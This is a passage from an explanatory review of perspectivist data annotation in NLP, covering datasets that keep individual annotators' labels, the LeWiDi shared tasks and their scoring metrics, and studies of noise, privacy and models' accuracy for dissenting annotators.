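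For joy, the majority label represented most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In the sentiment data, around a third of the annotators, more than 450 people, also agreed very little with the majority.

Some of these people were probably careless, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the low scores are likely due to chance. Each sentiment annotator labelled 40 texts on average, and a kappa computed from so few can easily be off by 0.15. But each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, and with about four votes per text in the sentiment data, this makes agreement look higher than it would against other people's votes alone.

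The researchers then tested whether the majority label represented some social groups less well than others. Only the sentiment dataset had the information needed for this test. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant.

This second result is much weaker than the first. The standard deviation within each racial group was about 0.26, five times the gap between the averages, and the reported test implies that race explains roughly 0.3% of the variation in agreement. The overall test for race gave p = 0.02, which would not pass the usual correction for running three tests. It also used about 2,390 scores, although the dataset has 1,481 annotators, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The experiment gives good reason to think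 that majority labels represent some individuals badly, but only slight evidence that they neglect a particular race, at least for sentiment. Hate speech could well be different, but the hate speech data lacked the information needed to check.

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset creators release each annotator's labels, preferably anonymized; add sociodemographic information where they can do so responsibly; and document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned texts to them. Plank credits Prabhakaran's group and Basile's with independently calling for individual labels. The manifesto includes only the first of the three recommendations, and a dataset such as MultiDomain Agreement can satisfy it without satisfying the second.

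### Plank's repository and the state of the lists

Plank published her overview as an online repository, Awesome Human Label Variation, and invited others to extend it. Her 2022 version lists 30 datasets, 11 of which also appear in the survey's table. Only six of the 30 concern undesirable language, a smaller share than in the survey's table. The others include grammar corrections, medical images, and ChaosNLI, for which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another.

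Plank's list differs from the survey's table because she was looking for human label variation, which she defines as plausible variation in labels, whether it comes from opinion, an ambiguous text or several correct answers. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that two views cannot both hold. Her list therefore suits people who study language in general, while the survey's table is more useful for hate speech. Her 2022 version omits the Jigsaw pools and ToxCR. She also asks less of dataset creators than the manifesto does, since she would welcome individual labels even for a small part of a dataset.

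The repository grew for a while but probably received little or no maintenance after 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-human-label-variation*, a copy from November 2025, includes a link to the manifesto and several datasets from 2023, but it has no visible entries from later years and still describes the 2023 shared task as ongoing. Context Awesome's *awesome-human-label-variation*, a directory page from June 2026, gives a count of 60 resources, so the repository was still online in 2026.

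The other lists are no more current. The survey's table appeared in a 2024 journal article, but its newest datasets date from 2022. According to the survey, collection through the manifesto lasted only those six months in 2022, and there is no sign that it resumed. None of the three lists appears to be maintained in 2026. Individual datasets can still be found elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts the Brexit tweets under an open licence, tagged "disaggregated" and "perspectivism".

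## How far dataset practice has changed, 2022 to 2026

The manifesto's signatories soon had a regular meeting, the Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP (NLPerspectives), which began in Marseille in June 2022 and has taken place every year since. *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2022) links to the manifesto's site. Four of its five editors had signed the manifesto, as had all five editors of *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2025).

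NLPerspectives lists 18 accepted papers for its fifth edition, held in Palma de Mallorca on 12 May 2026, and only five have a manifesto signatory among their authors. One of the five, Gavin Abercrombie's *What is Truth in NLP?*, is a retrospective marking the fifth edition. Cabitza gave the keynote, and his abstract repeats the advice from his joint paper with Basile that teams record how confident each expert was and how difficult the case seemed. A workshop on perspectivism mostly attracts people who already favour it, so its growth is weak evidence about how other teams publish their data.

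### Learning with Disagreements

Some signatories also help run Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of shared tasks for systems that learn from conflicting labels. The first edition took place in 2021, the same year as the manifesto, so it was probably not a response to the manifesto. Four of the nine organisers in 2023 had signed the manifesto, as had two of the eleven in 2025, Basile and Poesio.

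*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions of the LeWiDi shared task. The first combined six existing datasets of text and images, but only the humour dataset concerned a subjective judgement. More than 100 teams downloaded the data but few competed, possibly because the organisers' own baseline systems were hard to beat. The second used only subjective tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech. More than 130 groups registered and 30 submitted predictions. The third drew 53 registrations, and 15 teams took part.

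The 2025 edition used four datasets. The largest, MultiPICo, has 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, which 506 crowd workers labelled as ironic or not. The others cover sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. All four include each annotator's labels, age and gender.

Teams could enter two tasks. In Task A, a system predicts how the annotators' labels divide. In Task B, it predicts which label each annotator chose. One example from the paraphrase data shows the difference. Four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. Task A uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the predicted votes must move along the scale to match the real ones. Task B uses the average error for each annotator as a percentage of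 the scale's range. Two imaginary systems would score as follows, with 0 the best score on both tasks:

| Predicted ratings, in the same order | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 32.5% |
| 5, 4, −1, −3 | 0 | 65% |

The second system predicts the split between answers perfectly but gets every individual's answer wrong. It would help researchers find contested questions, but they couldn't use it to learn what a particular minority thinks.

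The organisers also stopped using cross-entropy, the soft loss described earlier, as a score. One defect is that it penalises even a perfect prediction when annotators disagree. A system that correctly predicts an even split scores 0.69, while one that gives 60% to a label everybody chose scores 0.51, and lower is better. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares, scores the same two predictions 0 and 0.8. The organisers adopted it for irony and sentence inference, and dropped all scores based on a single correct label.

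Several teams used individual annotator predictions, the goal of Task B, to produce the distributions for Task A. Sorensen and Choi, for instance, first trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement. They then trained it further on each competition dataset, prompted it with as many of an annotator's past labels as possible, and combined the individual predictions into a distribution. Their method requires knowing which labels came from the same person, so published percentages would not have been enough. But individual predictions were not always necessary, since the team that ranked first in Task A on irony entered no other part of the competition.

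### Counting the datasets

A list of datasets with individual labels doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out the datasets without them. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds in one field, the assessment of how well reasoned, persuasive or constructive an argument is. They searched papers published up to August 2024 and found 103 datasets, of which 24 (23%) included individual labels. The share rises to 28% after excluding the 18 datasets with automatically generated labels.

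These 24 datasets include individual labels for various reasons. Thirteen have ordinary aggregated labels with the individual ones released alongside, which is all the manifesto calls for. Three came out of research on personalised search for arguments, and two out of studies of how groups and individuals perceive arguments. Only six were introduced without aggregation in order to support perspectivist models or promote diversity in the labels.

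The dates of the 24 datasets suggest that motives have changed. Only one of the 15 datasets from before 2022 belongs to the group of six, compared with five of the nine from 2022 onwards. These numbers are small, and they do not show whether the share of datasets with individual labels rose, since that depends on how many of the other 79 are recent.

Documentation of the annotators is poorer still. Romberg and colleagues found no information about them for 45 of the 103 datasets. Only six of the 24 datasets with individual labels record personal attributes for each annotator. In three datasets, the creators had removed annotators for disagreeing with their peers, so even a full release would leave those annotators out. Annotation guidelines were available for only 32 datasets, but guidelines for another 14 became public after Romberg and colleagues wrote to the creators, so some of the other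 missing material may also exist unpublished.

The same researchers tested how much the choice of annotators matters. Experts, students and crowd workers had all rated the same 304 arguments from 1 to 3 for overall quality. A model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average ratings would be off by an average of 0.69 points against the students' averages and 0.43 against the crowd workers'. Much of this difference may be noise, because agreement was low even within the groups. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 among the three experts, who had devised the scheme themselves, and 0.23 among the students. Someone using only the experts' averages would see neither the differences between groups nor the disagreement within them.

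Outside argument quality, there are lists of datasets but no comparable count. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) lists 24 datasets that have both individual labels and annotator information, 18 of which appeared in 2023 or later. The 2024 survey by Frenda and colleagues had only seven such entries. The newer datasets include offensive language judged by people from 21 countries, Indonesian hate speech, emotional reactions to news, and two collections of people's preferences between language model answers. The practice has spread beyond the manifesto's signatories, who helped create at least seven of the 24 datasets, compared with six of the seven that Plank found on the manifesto's site in 2022.

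Perspectivist practice has not become the norm. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026) still describes language-processing projects as commonly assuming one truth per example and settling disagreement by aggregation.

### The manifesto's share in the change

Researchers who explain why they take disagreement seriously usually cite papers rather than the manifesto. Romberg and colleagues introduce the change by citing Basile's 2020 article, Plank's overview, the AAAI paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, and the survey by Frenda and colleagues. Basile wrote or co-wrote three of these four works. Xu and Jurgens credit the AAAI paper with formalising perspectivism. Basile's influence is therefore easy to document, but the manifesto's is harder to separate from that of the papers.

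Much of the change also has other origins. Leonardelli and colleagues trace doubts about a single correct interpretation back more than twenty years, and most of the 24 argument datasets with individual labels predate 2022. Interest has since spread to meetings outside the NLPerspectives series. *Proceedings of CoMeDi* (2025) comes from a new workshop on annotation disagreement and includes papers on word senses and politeness as well as hateful content. ICML, a large machine learning conference, accepted a position paper by Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*.

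The best evidence of a direct effect would be dataset creators naming the manifesto as their reason for publishing individual labels. The reviews sort datasets by purpose and content, not by their creators' reasons, so they cannot show whether the manifesto had this effect. It can be credited with some confidence for the 2022 collection of papers and datasets, which fed into the survey, and for helping to prompt the workshops. The number of datasets might well have grown without it.

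### Which annotators models predict badly

Researchers can now test perspectivist models on a scale that was impossible in 2020 because more labels have been published. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered 46 English datasets with yes-or-no labels or numerical ratings, including the Brexit tweets and Measuring Hate Speech. The datasets form 16 related families, 12 of which appear in Plank's repository.

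The team limited each dataset to 10,000 texts and 500 annotators, held back 5% of the labels for testing, and trained 15 algorithms on the rest. Some were multi-task models with a separate output for each annotator. Others came from recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how a person will rate a film. The team then examined whether predictions were worse for annotators who often disagree with others and for those who labelled few texts.

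An annotator's disagreement score is the share of other annotators who gave the same text a different label, averaged over texts. In the earlier example of six annotators, each member of the group of four would score 0.4 and each member of the pair 0.8. The team fitted a regression of the form

error = baseline + *b*₁ × disagreement + *b*₂ × sparsity + *c* × test labels.

Each combination of dataset and algorithm has its own baseline. Sparsity is the share of texts that the annotator did not label. The last term corrects for the number of test labels the annotator has. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual labels, divided by the squared range of the scale.

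The estimate of *b*₁ was 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), so an annotator who disagrees with others by one standard deviation more than average has an error 0.025 higher. This is 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels for an algorithm that answers only yes or no, or an extra 0.4 in squared error on a five-point scale. The result held when the team left out any one family of algorithms.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that such algorithms tend to be biased towards people with popular opinions. This would be awkward for perspectivism, because the algorithms meant to replace majority voting would be least accurate for the people it ignores. One possible reason is that most of these algorithms borrow information from other annotators, and someone with unusual views has fewer similar annotators to borrow from.

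But careless annotators would produce the same result. A person who clicks at random on a two-way choice disagrees with everybody about half the time, and no algorithm can predict their labels. The disagreement score cannot distinguish such a person from a thoughtful dissenter, and the team relied on the original creators to screen out invalid labels. Repeating the analysis with annotators who had labelled some texts twice and answered consistently would help separate the two.

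The estimate for sparsity was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who share little data probably don't receive worse predictions as a result. The evidence for this is weaker than the narrow interval implies, because the regression gives more weight to annotators with more test labels and excludes those with none. The people who shared the least data therefore have the least influence on the estimate. The team also didn't remove labels from any annotators to measure the effect.

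They also advise dataset creators who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement. This is close to the practice that Aroyo and Welty attacked in 2015. If everyone gave the same label, the labels would be very easy to predict, but only because the dataset would no longer contain any differences of view. The study did not test whether raising agreement improves predictions of people who really disagree.

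### Noise, privacy and haste

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) supports the new approach but lists several obstacles to it. The first is data quality. Teams have long used agreement between annotators to detect spam and careless work, and a team that values disagreement loses that check.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to label the same items again and found that they contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so the problem is larger than a few careless workers. Two people with exactly the same leanings on every item, each wavering independently, would also contradict each other about 25% of the time. Only disagreement above that level has to be explained by differences between people. Remembering earlier answers makes people look more consistent than they are, so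 the true level may be higher. Few researchers report such repeat tests, according to the paper's review of the field, so it is hard to know how much of the published disagreement is noise.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend repeat tests, several rounds of qualifying tasks before the main one, and an "unsure" option. VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 shared task, goes further. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote 1,933 explanations for their choices. All four then judged whether each explanation was valid, making 7,732 further judgements. This method separates mistakes from defensible readings more directly than any statistic, but it requires about four judgements for every label, and annotators who share a blind spot could still reject a minority's valid reading.

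Privacy is a more serious objection to collecting annotator information than to the manifesto, which asks only for labels. The paraphrase dataset records the age, gender, nationality and education of four people, whom a colleague could probably recognise. The Indonesian dataset includes disability, religion and presidential vote. Fleisig and colleagues add that collecting the opinions of minorities can burden them without bringing them a better service. They suggest using methods that need less data, using privacy-preserving machine learning, and letting communities keep control of their data.

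Teams could also ask annotators less sensitive questions. In earlier work on hate speech that Fleisig and colleagues cite, race helped predict annotators' labels, while gender and education did not. Social media habits and whether an annotator considered toxic content a problem helped a great deal. But one team in the 2025 shared task found nationality and ethnicity the most useful attributes, so teams can't always drop the sensitive questions.

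Institutions also reward researchers for collecting data quickly, while recruiting a representative group and involving it in the design takes time. Haste also affects the labels. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette (2024), *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, an ethical and methodological reply to critics, on annotators' working conditions. Poor conditions make people less consistent, and a detailed labelling scheme can then inflate disagreement, so a tired worker's labels may look like a distinct point of view. The manifesto's request for labels adds almost nothing to the time pressure, but the companion papers' advice to recruit more people and question them more closely adds to it.

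Testing is the hardest of these problems to solve with better data. Fleisig and colleagues repeat Plank's observation that most perspectivist papers still test their models against averaged labels. They see this as more than habit, because most systems must eventually give one answer and researchers have few other ways to judge it. The newer LeWiDi scores measure how well a system predicts people's votes, but a moderation system that predicts a four-to-two split perfectly must still remove the post or leave it up. Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap in work on fairness, where researchers report differences in performance between groups but rarely specify which outcome would be fair.

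Fleisig and colleagues want developers to make that choice openly, somewhere between a "democratic" procedure that counts everyone equally and an "expert-driven" one that consults only some people. For a medical task, they would exclude annotators without medical training. For a task where a community sets its own norms, they would include all its members. They also count lived experience as expertise, which could justify giving the targets of hate speech more weight than a simple vote would.
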